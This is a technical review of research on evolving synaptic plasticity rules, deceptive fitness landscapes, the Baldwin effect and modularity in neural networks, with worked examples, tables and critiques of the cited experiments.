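Most evolved rules are hard to interpret because they consist of many real-valued coefficients. In *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions*, Yaman, Iacca and colleagues (2019) used rules small enough to read. Every neuron in their networks was either on or off, and a signal marked each step as good (+1) or bad (−1). There are therefore eight possible situations for each connection, depending on whether the sending neuron is on, whether the receiving neuron is on, and whether the step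 was good. A rule is a table that lists whether to raise the weight, lower it or leave it unchanged in each situation, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. A genetic algorithm searched over these rules and a learning rate together.

The agent lived on a grid of 100 × 100 cells with 50 green and 50 blue items. It sensed the three nearest cells through a network with 20 hidden neurons and about 200 weights. The weights were random at the start of each life, and all were updated using the same table. Green items were good and blue ones bad in summer, and the reverse in winter. The season changed every 5,000 steps, and each life had four seasons. After every update, the program rescaled the weights coming into each neuron to a fixed overall length, which limits their growth much as the cap does.

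Yaman and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm 30 times and kept the ten best rules from each run. Of these 300 rules, 164 had the same table. Rules with this table change weights only after a bad step, when they lower the weights from active neurons to other active neurons and raise the weights from active neurons to inactive ones.

In the T-maze, this rule would lower the left weight and raise the right one after an empty trip to the left, and it would leave both unchanged after a successful trip. The left weight would stay at 0.6 through any number of successes, and with steps of 0.25, a single empty trip would be enough to make the animal switch. Successes don't strengthen the animal's preference, so it has no extra preference to undo later. If rewards were noisy, the rule would make the animal switch too readily unless the steps were small.

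The score was the number of good items collected minus the number of bad ones, averaged over the seasons:

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hand-coded agent that knows the current season | 67 |
| Fixed weights found by hill climbing | 59 |
| Best evolved rule | 50 |
| Standard rule: strengthen after good steps, weaken after bad | 0.2 |

Hill climbing, a search that makes random changes to a single network and keeps the improvements, scored 59, which makes sense only as the score of a network tuned to one season. The agent's sensors gave no indication of the season, so a network with fixed weights that did well in summer would have lost about as much in winter and averaged near zero. The evolved rule reached 50 even though it started from random weights and lost points for its mistakes after every change of season, so its score is more impressive than it looks in the table.

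The standard rule's low score is surprising because its signal can go negative. Its agents collected good and bad items in nearly equal numbers and hit the walls about 600 times. Yaman and colleagues think the problem was learning from success. Good signals kept coming after the agent had mastered the task, and each one changed the weights slightly, eventually damaging what the agent had learned. The evolved rules fit this explanation. The three tables that changed weights only after bad steps had median scores between 42 and 49. The best table that also changed weights after good steps had a median of 28.

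Agents with the winning rule hit walls a few times at the start of each season, although walls were bad in every season. The same network handled food and walls, and Yaman and colleagues suggest that relearning how to respond to food disturbed the response to walls.

A second task produced different rules. The agent had to catch ten moving prey and avoid ten moving predators, and the two groups swapped colours halfway through its life. All the successful rules changed weights after good steps as well as bad ones, and their learning rates were about ten times higher. The best rule scored 32, compared with 42 for hill climbing. Yaman and colleagues attribute the fast learning to the animals' random movement, which forced the agent to adjust quickly. Learning only from mistakes is therefore a good solution to one foraging task but not a general principle.

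### When the reward comes late

In both of these tasks, the agent received feedback after nearly every step that mattered. In most real tasks the reward comes later, long after the activity of the neurons responsible for it has changed. Yaman and colleagues' work on delayed plasticity deals with this by having each connection record how often its two neurons were in each of the four combinations of on and off during an attempt at the task. A threshold turns each of these four frequencies into a 0 or a 1. At the end of the attempt, the rule uses the four digits and a signal to look up how to change the connection. The signal is +1 if the agent did at least as well as on its previous attempt and −1 if it did worse.

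The table now has 2⁴ × 2 = 32 entries, and there are about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ possible tables. The genetic algorithm also set four real numbers, including the learning rate and the threshold. It searched with a population of only 14 for 300 generations.

The task was a maze with three successive forks and eight endpoints, one of which was the goal. The agent could sense walls but not the goal, so it had to remember its turns. It therefore had a recurrent network, with 20 hidden neurons. Each life began with random weights and consisted of 100 attempts. The goal's location differed between lives but stayed fixed within each life.

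With the best evolved rule, the agent reached the goal in 30 of 40 lives, compared with 14 for hill climbing. After 1,000 attempts, the evolved rule had succeeded in 39 lives and hill climbing in 30. After 10,000 attempts, both methods succeeded in every life, and their routes did not differ significantly in length. The record of activity therefore makes learning faster, but hill climbing catches up if it has enough time.

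Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about changing tasks. The score was the agent's best attempt in a life, so a rule could score well even if the agent found the goal once and then lost it. Some rules also stopped improving after about 100 attempts, the length of life for which they had evolved. Lange and Sprekeler's trained networks were tied to their training lifetime in much the same way. Yaman and colleagues got better results by resetting the weights at random every 100 attempts and keeping the best network found so far. They left the effects of changing conditions during life to future work.

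### How many rules does a network need?

In Yaman and colleagues' networks, every connection follows the same rule. The connections differ only in their starting weights and the activity that passes through them. A genome can instead hold a separate rule for each neuron or connection. This lets evolution give different parts of the network different roles in advance, but it makes the genome much longer.

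The cost is easy to count for a controller that Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used for a four-legged robot. It has 28 inputs and layers of 128, 64 and 8 neurons, which makes 12,288 connections. The standard rule has five coefficients (η, A, B, C and D), so the alternatives are:

| What the genome holds | Number of rules | Numbers to evolve |
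|---|---|---|
| One rule for the whole network | 1 | 5 |
| One rule for each neuron's incoming connections | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fixed weights and no learning | 0 | 12,288 |
| One rule for each connection | 12,288 | 61,440 |

Researchers worked with rules for individual connections well before they had the computing power for networks of this size. EPFL's *Evolution of Adaptation Rules* project put local Hebbian rules in the genome to help robots adapt to unpredictable changes. One of its aims was to stop evolution from storing accidental regularities, such as the ratio between the lengths of two walls, in inherited weights. Floreano and Urzelai's robot controllers from 2000 avoided this by starting with random weights instead of inherited ones. Najarro and Risi describe these networks as having 12 neurons and 144 connections, with a choice of four types of Hebbian rule.

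Risi and Stanley (2010), in *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules*, saw a serious problem with evolving a rule for every connection separately. They instead evolved a second, smaller network that uses each connection's location to compute how it should change. Nearby connections can then have similar rules without each rule having to evolve independently.

### Half a million coefficients and no reward

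Najarro and Risi instead searched for all the coefficients, using the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues to optimize the coefficients rather than the weights. Each network began every life with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and the rules then changed its weights at every time step. The network received no reward signal during life, and only the outer loop used reward.

The larger of Najarro and Risi's two tasks was a racing game in which the network steers a car from the image on the screen. The layers that process the image had fixed weights. The rest of the network had 91,328 plastic connections with five coefficients each, or 456,640 in total. They ran the search three times for each kind of network. On 100 randomly generated tracks, the best plastic network averaged 872 points and the best network with fixed weights averaged 711. PPO, a standard method that trains by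 gradient descent, had scored 865, and the best method at the time had scored 914.

The network drives this well even though its weights start at random in every race, but the score doesn't show how much it learns from the race. The rules have five times as many coefficients as there are weights, so they could in principle encode a network that already knows how to drive. If A, B and C are zero, a weight changes by ηD at every step, regardless of neural activity. With ηD = 0.01, a weight that starts near 0 reaches about 1 in 100 steps. A set of such rules would build roughly the same network in every life, however the car was driving. Najarro and Risi observed that the weights kept varying throughout life and that the networks could recover after a large part of their weights was set to zero, but rules that ignore neural activity could also produce that recovery.

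The robot task is a better test of adaptation. The network had to make a four-legged robot walk as far as possible in 1,000 time steps. During evolution, it controlled either an intact robot or one with a damaged right front leg. The test added a robot with a damaged left front leg. Najarro and Risi report that the plastic network adapted to the new damage and that a network with fixed weights did not. However, the robot's body changed only between lifetimes, and the one unfamiliar body was the mirror image of the damaged body used during evolution.

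The lack of a reward signal also limits the changes these networks can handle. A damaged leg alters the robot's movements and therefore its sensor readings, and a Hebbian rule can respond to those. In the T-maze, only the food's location changes, so a network that receives no information about the food cannot detect the change, however many coefficients its rules contain.

### Merging the rules

If a genome can encode a separate learning rule for every connection, evolution may fit those rules closely to the particular conditions it encounters. Biologists point out that real genomes are far too small to specify every connection in a brain. This limit, called the genomic bottleneck, may force evolution to find rules that work in a wider range of conditions. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) tried to learn a small set of shared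 rules directly and found it difficult.

In *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* (2021), Pedersen and Risi got around the difficulty of learning a few rules directly. They began with one rule per connection, grouped similar rules, replaced each group with a single shared rule and continued evolving. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues, 2025) gives the total after merging as about 1,900 parameters, or about 3% of the 61,440 that Najarro and Risi's robot needed. Pedersen and Risi evolved the rules on one standard robot body and tested them on 30 new ones, so, as in the earlier robot experiment, the unfamiliar conditions came only at test. The networks with fewer rules were more robust, which supports the bottleneck idea. But the difficulty of learning a few rules directly suggests that extra coefficients can still help during the search, even if the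 final network is better without them.

Ferigo and colleagues' 2024 method gives each neuron one rule. According to Hammami and colleagues, that rule updates all of the neuron's incoming weights throughout life, and a separate genetic algorithm supplies the starting weights. The four-legged robot's controller would need 1,000 coefficients for these rules. But if evolution also has to find the 12,288 starting weights, it searches for at least as many values as it would for a network with fixed weights. The network would then have evolved starting weights to rely on, unlike Najarro and Risi's.

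(Another line of work trains plasticity coefficients by gradient descent, which makes large numbers of them less of an obstacle.)

### Adding plasticity after evolution

Hammami and colleagues evolved a robot controller with fixed weights, which they call its genetic memory. Only when the robot was deployed did they turn on plasticity, using a Hebbian rule they had designed themselves. The weights returned to their inherited values at the end of each trial.

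The robot was a simulated e-puck, a small wheeled robot with eight light sensors and eight distance sensors. It had to turn right in a T-maze if a light was on and left if it was off. Its controller evolved under bright background light for 30 generations, with a population of 50. The researchers then tested it with the background light cut to a tenth. The task changed only between evolution and the test.

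In bright light, the evolved controller stopped about 0.03 from the goal, in the simulator's units of distance. In dim light, the errors were 0.39 for left turns and 0.54 for right. With the Hebbian rule switched on, they returned to 0.0295 and 0.0327, the same as the unaided controller's errors in bright light. Separate runs in different lighting would be unlikely to agree to four decimal places by chance. Hammami and colleagues say they judged success by whether the robot got the same position error, so these figures are best read as a record that the robot reached the goal. Each condition has only one figure per direction, so the reliability of the improvement is unknown.

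The rule itself looks much like the plain Hebbian rule that locked in the animal's first choice. It strengthens connections according to a running average of how often their neurons have been active together, and it limits every weight to between −2 and 2. A live measure of the robot's performance, F, sets the speed:

effective rate = base rate × max(0.2, F)

The learning rate is always positive, so a robot that performs badly learns more slowly but in the same direction. In familiar bright light, where it didn't need to adapt, the robot with the Hebbian rule immediately turned left and got stuck near the wall. Hammami and colleagues attribute this to a base rate that was too high, and they acknowledge that the method needs a way to detect whether anything has changed.

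They also had to set the base rate by hand for each experiment. It was 0.002 for the change of light and 0.000015, more than a hundred times lower, for a second test in which extra obstacles narrowed the corridors. The fixed controller crashed in that second test, and the adaptive one got through. An engineer who has to try the new environment to choose the rate loses much of the advantage of adapting on the spot. The performance measure also includes the robot's distance from the goal, so the adaptive controller gets information that the fixed one lacks.

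The robots that Hammami and colleagues evolved could not learn during evolution, so learning had no influence on which genomes survived. The method therefore does not show the Baldwin effect, in which learning during life influences the course of evolution, although Hammami and colleagues say it does.

### What does the proof establish?

In a June 2026 preprint, Lin and Chen make a more ambitious claim. They give a mathematical guarantee for a method in which evolution chooses the network's structure and a reward-modulated Hebbian rule adjusts its weights during life. They use three standard rules, each multiplied by the reward, rather than evolving the rules.

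The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total loss of the method over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single network, with the best single set of weights, that one could pick afterwards. Lin and Chen show that the expected regret is at most

C·D·U·√T + √(T·log M / 2)

M is the number of candidate structures, D measures the size of the region the weights may occupy, U is the largest possible plasticity step, and C is a constant. Both terms grow with √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, with 1,000 structures and 500 rounds, the second term adds about 0.08 per round when the maximum possible loss is 1.

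The proof relies on several simplifications. There is a finite list of structures, whereas an evolving population keeps inventing new ones, and the method learns the loss of every structure on the list in every round. These are common assumptions in a first analysis, and Lin and Chen are open about them. Another assumption does far more of the work. For the current weights wₜ and any alternative weights w, it requires

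loss(wₜ) − loss(w) ≤ C · ⟨w − wₜ, uₜ⟩

where uₜ is the plasticity step, and the angle brackets measure how far that step points from wₜ towards w. So if some other weights would have done better, the plasticity rule must already be pushing the network in their direction. Whether a local Hebbian rule does this is precisely what one would like to know, and the proof takes it for granted.

In the T-maze, the assumption fails when the animal most needs to learn, which is when it enters an empty arm. In the proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and uₜ is the reward times some local activity. An empty arm gives a reward of 0, so uₜ and the right-hand side of the inequality are both 0. The inequality then implies that no other weights would have done better, but weights that favoured the other arm would have led the animal to the food. The assumption fails here because the reward is 0, which is also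 why a rule of 0.5 × reward leaves the animal stuck.

Even where the assumption holds, low regret is a modest achievement if the task keeps changing, because regret is measured against one fixed network. When foods swap halfway through life, a method that only matched the eat-everything forager would have no regret, even though a learner does far better.

The experiments use four standard control tasks that don't change: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and making a one-legged and a two-legged robot move forward. The baseline is NEAT, a widely used algorithm that evolves a network's structure and weights together. All methods reached the maximum score on the pole task. On each of the other three tasks, the version with the best plastic rule for that task beat NEAT over 30 runs each: 324 to 312 on the lander, 2,984 to 2,680 on the one-legged robot, and 233 to 150 on the two-legged robot.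 These differences were statistically significant.

However, the comparison somewhat favored the plastic rules, because Lin and Chen chose the best of 16 settings for each plastic rule but the best of only 4 for NEAT, and they reported the same runs they had used to choose. NEAT also seems to have been a weak baseline on the two-legged robot. Turning off its weight mutations as a control raised its score from 150 to 195, which removes more than half of the apparent benefit of plasticity. With a budget of 10 million time steps for every method, the gradient-trained PPO and SAC did better than all the evolved networks on both walking robots.

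In the main experiments, offspring also inherited the weights their parents had acquired during life, so plasticity could improve the starting weights of later generations as well as performance within a life. Lin and Chen report similar results without this inheritance, which suggests that most of the benefit came within each life. On the two-legged robot, all three plastic rules did best at 0.00025, the lowest learning rate in the search, so an even lower rate might have done better.

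## Why does selection often stop short of general learning?

A one-line rule can handle a reversal in the T-maze, yet evolution often fails to find it or anything similar. Some runs end with a good fixed behaviour. Others produce a network that adapts without changing its weights, or one that learns only in the situations its ancestors met.

### When a step towards learning lowers the score

Suppose the T-maze has a large reward of 1 in one arm and a small reward of 0.2 in the other. An animal makes 100 trips in its life. The large reward starts on the left, and the rewards swap places halfway through. An animal born to always turn left scores 60. A learner also starts by turning left, but it repeats its turn after a large reward and changes arms after a small one. It makes one mistake, on the first trip after the swap, and scores 99.2.

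Suppose a left-turner has an offspring with a new connection from its reward sensor to a modulatory neuron, but with the wrong sign. This mutant leaves an arm when it finds the large reward there and stays when it finds the small one, so it scores 21.6. Reversing the sign of one weight would raise its score to 99.2, but selection by score will probably eliminate it first. The search is deceptive, as it was in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit task, because following the score leads away from the best solution.

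Deception gets worse as learning contributes less to fitness. Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009) point out in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* that when this contribution is marginal, evolution is likely to raise fitness in other ways first. For example, if the rewards swap in only one life in ten and the large reward otherwise stays on the left, the left-turner averages 96 and the learner 99.9. A clumsier learner that takes a wrong turn on 5% of its trips loses about 4 points and falls just behind the left-turner. When the rewards swap in every life, the same clumsy learner is about 35 points ahead.

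The remedy that Risi and colleagues tested was novelty search, which ignores the score and selects networks for behaving differently from others. A common measure of the novelty of a network x is

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ d(x, nᵢ)

Here n₁ … nₖ are the k networks, from the current population and an archive of earlier networks, that behave most like x, and d measures how much two behaviours differ. In the example, d could be the number of trips on which two animals turn different ways. The mutant with the wrong sign differs from the left-turners on 50 trips, so in a population of left-turners it counts as very novel and gets to reproduce. An offspring with the sign reversed would differ from this mutant on 99 trips.

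In a T-maze whose deceptiveness they could adjust, Risi and colleagues found that novelty search significantly outperformed fitness-based search because it fostered adaptive behaviour. A follow-up, *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search* (Risi, Hughes and Stanley, 2010), reports that novelty search discovered potential stepping stones to adaptive behaviour that fitness-based search missed. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014), in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, found similar results in three new versions of the maze, which required agents to communicate, remember or learn. Fitness-based search often produced simple behaviours that did none of these things, while novelty search often produced the desired behaviours.

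There is therefore fairly good evidence that deception is an obstacle in T-mazes. It is harder to say whether novelty search would help as much elsewhere, because a T-maze allows few meaningfully different behaviours and the experimenter has to choose how to describe them. If the description is a list of turns from a single life, an animal that turns right on trips 2 to 51 regardless of reward looks identical to the mutant that responds to reward.

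Another way to avoid deception is to change the task so that the intermediate step is rewarded. Soltoggio and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Soltoggio and Jones in which the reward in a T-maze ran out if the agent kept visiting the same place. Switching arms at random then earned more reward than returning to the same one, even for an agent that could not learn from reward. Exploration evolved first, and learning from reward then evolved earlier than it did without the change.

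Evolution can stall on a task even when selection doesn't favour the wrong solutions. In a 2007 foraging experiment that the same survey describes, fitness stagnated for about 1,000 generations of 100 individuals. Then one network evolved to use the reward signal to change its weights, fitness jumped, and selection refined the new ability. The early steps towards learning may not have raised fitness in this experiment.

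### Adaptive networks whose weights stay fixed

A network can also adapt well enough to be selected without synaptic plasticity. For example, a neuron that switches on when its total input exceeds 0.5 and has a connection of weight 1 back to itself will stay on once it is on, because it supplies itself with an input of 1. If the animal then meets poison and a pain sensor fires through a connection of weight −2, the total drops to −1 and the neuron switches off. It stays off after the pain stops because it no longer receives any input. The neuron's state now records that the animal met poison, although no weight has changed.

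Researchers built networks that could hold information in their activity well before they had good plastic networks to compare them with. Yamauchi and Beer (1994) used leaky integrators, neurons whose activity builds up with input and then gradually decays, so past events keep influencing behaviour for a while. According to Soltoggio and colleagues, Blynel and Floreano compared recurrent networks of this type with plastic ones in 2002 and 2003 and found that they performed about as well.

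Their survey also cites a foraging comparison that shows how the two kinds of network solved the same problem. In *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses*, Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003) simulated a two-wheeled robot in a field with eight items. In each trial the items were either all food or all poison, and the robot could find out which only by eating one. It then received a pleasure or pain signal for 20 of the trial's 750 time steps. Each network went through eight trials covering two types of item, and each type was edible in half of its trials and poisonous in the other half.

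Fitness was in effect 32 plus the number of food items eaten minus the number of poisonous ones. A robot that eats everything, nothing, or only the first type of item scores 32, so fixed policies gain nothing in this task. A robot that stops after its first taste of poison scores 60, because it has to eat one poisonous item in each of the four poison trials.

NEAT evolved populations of 500 networks under two conditions, both of which allowed recurrent connections. In one, all weights stayed fixed during a trial. In the other, each connection could either keep a fixed weight or follow one of three evolved Hebbian rules.

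| | Fixed weights | Plastic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a consistent solution | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Generations per run | 350 | 500 |
| Best run solved the task by | generation 250 | generation 350 |
| Typical response after eating poison | drives to a wall | spins in place |
| Typical network with hidden neurons removed | still works, less accurately | fails |

The fixed-weight solution relied on a trick. A strong self-connection kept the robot's left-turn output active, as in the neuron above, until a pain signal suppressed it. The right-turn output then spun the robot until it faced away from the food, and the robot drove straight to a wall, where there was no more food.

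The plastic solution involved much more of the network. In a typical example, 16 connections (22% of the total) changed in opposite directions depending on whether the trial contained food or poison. Eight of these did so for both types of item, so the network could distinguish food from poison regardless of how the items looked. Stanley and colleagues suggest that these networks never evolved the wall trick because it requires stable weights, and their weights began to change early in evolution. Learning rules also gave evolution more parameters to search.

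This experiment produced five working networks with fixed weights, and even one is enough to refute the claim that adaptation requires synaptic plasticity. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit networks, whose weights also stayed fixed during life, refute it too. The evidence that fixed-weight solutions evolve more reliably is much weaker. Two of the ten runs failed, both of them plastic, but if the two methods were equally reliable, two failures would both be plastic 22% of the time. The plasticity rules also had no reward term, and Lin and Chen attribute the plastic networks' poor performance to this.

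The task also required little memory, since a robot had to retain only one yes-or-no fact per trial and never had to revise it. A network of 100 neurons can store what it learns in only 100 activities but in up to 10,000 weights, so plasticity may become more useful when there is more to remember. Stanley and colleagues left open whether fixed-weight networks would cope with harder tasks. Either way, an experimenter who wants to evolve synaptic plasticity can't assume that a task requiring adaptation will favour it.

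### Answers fitted to the training cases

A network that learns in every situation it met during evolution may still fail in a new one, as Chalmers's single-task rules did. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) examines this problem in plastic networks, using a task small enough to test every possible case.

The task imitates a Skinner box, the cage in which psychologists train animals to press levers. There are four lights and four levers, and each light has one correct lever. Several lights can share a lever, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of associations. A network gets 90 episodes to learn a set. In each episode, a light comes on, the network chooses a lever, and it then receives a positive or negative reward signal and a copy of its choice. A neuromodulated Hebbian rule with a learning rate of 0.04 updates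 the weights.

Evolution has to link the reward to a modulatory neuron, confine the change to the lever the network chose, and apply it to a connection between the lights and the levers. Every solution Tonelli and Mouret found had at least two hidden neurons.

During evolution, fitness depended on only one to seven of the 256 sets. With one training set, a network that has that set built in gets a perfect score without learning, but it presses the right lever only 25% of the time across all 256 sets. With seven training sets, a network could store all seven and use the rewards to select the one that applies. Selecting one of seven stored sets takes less than 3 bits of information, whereas identifying any of the 256 takes 8.

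Such a network would look like a moderately good learner on new cases. If it always used the best-fitting stored answer, it would get about 55% of the associations right across all 256 sets. A score well above 25% on unseen cases is therefore not enough to show general learning.

Tonelli and Mouret tested the best network from each run on all 256 sets. Their main question was how the genome should describe the network, and they compared three encodings:

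- A direct encoding lists each neuron and connection separately.
- A map-based encoding describes groups of four identical neurons and connects them group by group, so it must treat all members of a group alike.
- A simplified version of HyperNEAT uses a second small network to compute each connection from the positions of its neurons, much as Risi and Stanley's method computes learning rules.

The experiment had 630 runs, 30 for each combination of encoding and number of training sets. Populations of 400 networks evolved for up to 4,000 generations, and selection rewarded novel behaviour as well as fitness to keep the search from converging too early.

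With the direct encoding, the score on all 256 sets rose steadily with the number of training sets. Tonelli and Mouret found that this encoding needed at least six training sets to match the score the map-based encoding reached with two. The HyperNEAT-like encoding was in between.

They measured a network's regularity by counting its automorphisms, the ways of rearranging its neurons that leave the wiring unchanged. A network with four interchangeable copies of the same circuit has 4! = 24 automorphisms, and a network with no symmetry has one. All the map-based networks had some symmetry, as did 80 to 100% of the HyperNEAT-like ones. Of the directly encoded networks, 20% had some symmetry after evolution on one set, and 60 to 70% did after evolution on six or more. The directly encoded networks with some symmetry also learned significantly better than those with none.

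The likely reason is that regular encodings create connections that have no use yet. If the only training set pairs the first light with lever B, a network gains nothing from plastic connections between that light and the other three levers. With a direct encoding, those connections can be lost without lowering fitness. A map-based encoding connects the whole group of lights to the whole group of levers, so the connections already exist when a new set pairs the first light with lever D.

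Symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for general learning. One directly encoded network, evolved on six sets, scored 0.99 with only two automorphisms. It seems to have used a single modulatory neuron to control all its plastic connections. The best HyperNEAT-like network evolved on one set had 24 automorphisms but scored only 0.70. That is still far above the 0.25 it would get from a single stored answer.

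The benefit of regular encodings is uncertain for two reasons. First, the task is symmetrical, since all four lights pose the same problem, and both regular encodings grouped neurons in fours to match. An encoding that favoured the wrong groups might do harm. Second, the comparison of symmetric and asymmetric networks seems to combine runs with different numbers of training sets. More sets made networks both more symmetric and better at learning, which could account for part of the correlation between symmetry and learning. The comparison between encodings avoids this problem because it holds the number of sets constant.

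### When the learned answer becomes inborn

If the task never changes, learning may evolve and then disappear. Individuals that can learn the right behaviour survive, and their descendants may gradually acquire mutations that make parts of it inborn. This is the Baldwin effect, and it does not require offspring to inherit anything their parents learned.

Hinton and Nowlan made the idea influential in 1987 with a simulation that Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, describe and repeat. A genome specifies 20 connections, each of which is correct, wrong or plastic, and a network is useful only if all 20 are correct. An individual sets its plastic connections at random, up to 1,000 times. If it hits on the right combination at guess g, its fitness is

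1 + 19 · (1 − g/1000)

An individual born with all 20 connections correct has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Without learning, the fitness landscape is a single spike, because 19 correct connections are worth no more than none. Learning adds a slope around the spike. If none of its fixed connections are wrong, an individual with ten plastic connections has an average fitness of about 7.9, and one with five has about 19.4.

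Hinton and Nowlan claimed that learning had guided evolution towards the inborn solution in their simulation. Fontanari and Santos object that it showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, because the wrong genes vanished but many of the plastic ones remained. For the Baldwin effect, the plastic genes have to vanish too. Selection against them is weak once few are left, since going from five plastic connections to none raises fitness by only about 3%. When Fontanari and Santos repeated the simulation, every individual had a plastic gene at one particular position by generation 91. The model has no mutation, so a fully inborn solution was impossible from then on.

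They then ran the model many thousands of times and followed each run until every genome was identical or the inborn solution had become impossible. With learning, the population of 1,000 reached the fully inborn solution in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, they estimated the probability at about one in ten million by extrapolating from simulations that started with more of the correct genes. So the effect occurs in this model, even though the original simulation had not shown it. However, learning made the inborn solution less likely when plastic genes were rare at the start and about half of all genes were correct.

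When a task changes over time, evolution can still build in the parts that stay constant, such as how to steer or avoid walls, and leave the parts that change to learning.

### How to tell learning from a stored response

A network could get a high lifetime score under any of these outcomes, so an experimenter has to alter the network or its surroundings to find out which one evolved. The obvious first step is to test it on unfamiliar cases, which, according to Tonelli and Mouret, earlier experiments with plastic networks had not done. Testing every case soon becomes impractical, because five lights and five levers allow 3,125 sets of light-lever pairings, and ten of each allow 10 billion. For larger tasks, the experimenter needs to test a random sample of new cases and calculate what a network would score using stored answers alone.

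The experimenter can also falsify the feedback. If rewards are random, a network that learns from them should do much worse, while one that follows a built-in routine will behave as before. Reversing the rewards is even more informative, because a network that learns from them should then learn the wrong responses. For networks that receive no reward signal, such as Najarro and Risi's, the experimenter can compare the weights that develop after very different experiences. If the weights are nearly the same every time, the learning rules are building a fixed controller.

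To find out where a network stores what it has learned, the experimenter can intervene halfway through its lifetime, either resetting all the neurons' activity and leaving the weights alone, or restoring the original weights and leaving the activity alone. A network that relies on synaptic plasticity should recover after its activity is reset, but lose what it had learned when its original weights are restored. A recurrent network with fixed weights should forget when its activity is reset.

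Even a network that can learn any of the 256 association sets may be unable to replace one with another. Tonelli and Mouret gave the plastic weights new random values before each set, so their networks never had to unlearn anything. Under their rule, a weight changes by at most 0.04 per time step, so a strong preference could take hundreds of steps to undo. Changing the correct levers partway through a network's life, without resetting its weights, would show whether it can replace what it has learned.

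## Do changing goals make evolved networks modular?

The number of mutations a population needs to re-adapt to a changed task depends on how its networks are wired. Suppose one group of a forager's neurons recognises colours and another decides what to eat. When the foods swap, only the second group has to change. If every neuron contributes to both jobs, a mutation that corrects the choice of food may also damage colour recognition.

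A network is modular if its neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Engineers often build machines this way, and biologists find modules at every scale from proteins to food webs, but simulated evolution rarely produces them. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and are usually slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is almost always a mutation that links two modules and raises fitness.

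Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, proposed that modules evolve when goals change but each new goal combines the same subgoals differently. They called these modularly varying goals.

### Two goals built from the same parts

Kashtan and Alon's first experiment evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. Each circuit had four inputs (X, Y, Z and W), and the goal alternated every 20 generations between

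G₁ = (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

G₂ = (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Both goals need the same two XOR results and differ only in how they combine them.

The two goals require the same output for 8 of the 16 possible inputs and different outputs for the other 8. A circuit cannot learn, and its inputs don't show which goal applies, so no fixed circuit can average more than 75% correct across the two goals. A population can do better only by re-adapting after each switch.

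A modular circuit makes it easy to switch between the goals "a OR b" and "a AND b". Four NAND gates can compute an XOR, so two groups of four gates can produce the two subgoal answers, a and b. Three more gates can combine them. For OR, the first of these gates receives a twice, the second receives b twice, and the third receives the outputs of the other two. If one input of the first gate moves from a to b, and one input of the second moves from b to a, both gates receive a and b, and the circuit computes AND. This changes only two connections and leaves the XOR groups untouched.

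### Scoring modularity

To test whether circuits like this evolve, an experimenter needs a measure of modularity. The usual one is a score called Q. For a network with L connections and a proposed division into modules,

Q = Σ [lᵢ/L − (dᵢ/2L)²]

The sum runs over the modules, where lᵢ is the number of connections inside module i and dᵢ is the total number of connection ends attached to its neurons. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the module, and the second is the share expected if the same ends were joined at random. An algorithm searches for the division of the network into modules that gives the highest Q.

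Take two triangles joined by a single connection. There are seven connections in total. If each triangle is a module, it has three connections inside it and seven connection ends, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36

If the whole network is treated as one module, Q is 1 − 1 = 0.

A raw Q is hard to interpret because even a network without clear modules usually has some division that scores above zero. For example, the same six neurons could form a ring with one connection straight across it. Each neuron would have as many connections as before, but the best division would still give a Q of about 0.12. Kashtan and Alon therefore used a normalised version:

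Qₘ = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average Q of random networks in which each neuron has the same number of connections as in the network being measured, and Q_max is the highest Q for such networks. If the ring had the average Q and the two triangles had the highest, the ring would score 0 and the triangles 1.

### What switching did

Kashtan and Alon compared populations that evolved towards G₁ alone with populations whose goal switched. They then did the same with small neural networks that received input from a simple artificial retina of eight pixels. Some patterns on each side of the retina counted as objects. The network had to report whether there were objects on both sides or, under the alternative goal, on at least one side.

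| | Fixed goal | Switching goals |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits: runs that found a perfect solution | 36 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Circuits: generations needed | about 9,000 | about 1,400 |
| Circuits: normalised modularity | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Retina networks: generations needed | about 21,000 | about 2,800 |
| Retina networks: normalised modularity | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The circuits that evolved under switching goals had separate XOR modules and a third module that combined their outputs. After each switch, the population returned to a perfect score in about five generations, and the solutions to the two goals differed by only two connections, as in the hand-built example. With 20 generations between switches, these populations could have a perfect circuit about three quarters of the time.

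The short interval between goal switches lets selection favor lineages that can adapt quickly. A lineage that needs ten changes to reach the other goal may not get there before the goal switches back, and one that needs only two will repeatedly overtake it. Selection could not prepare the inborn red-eaters this way because their swap was thousands of generations away.

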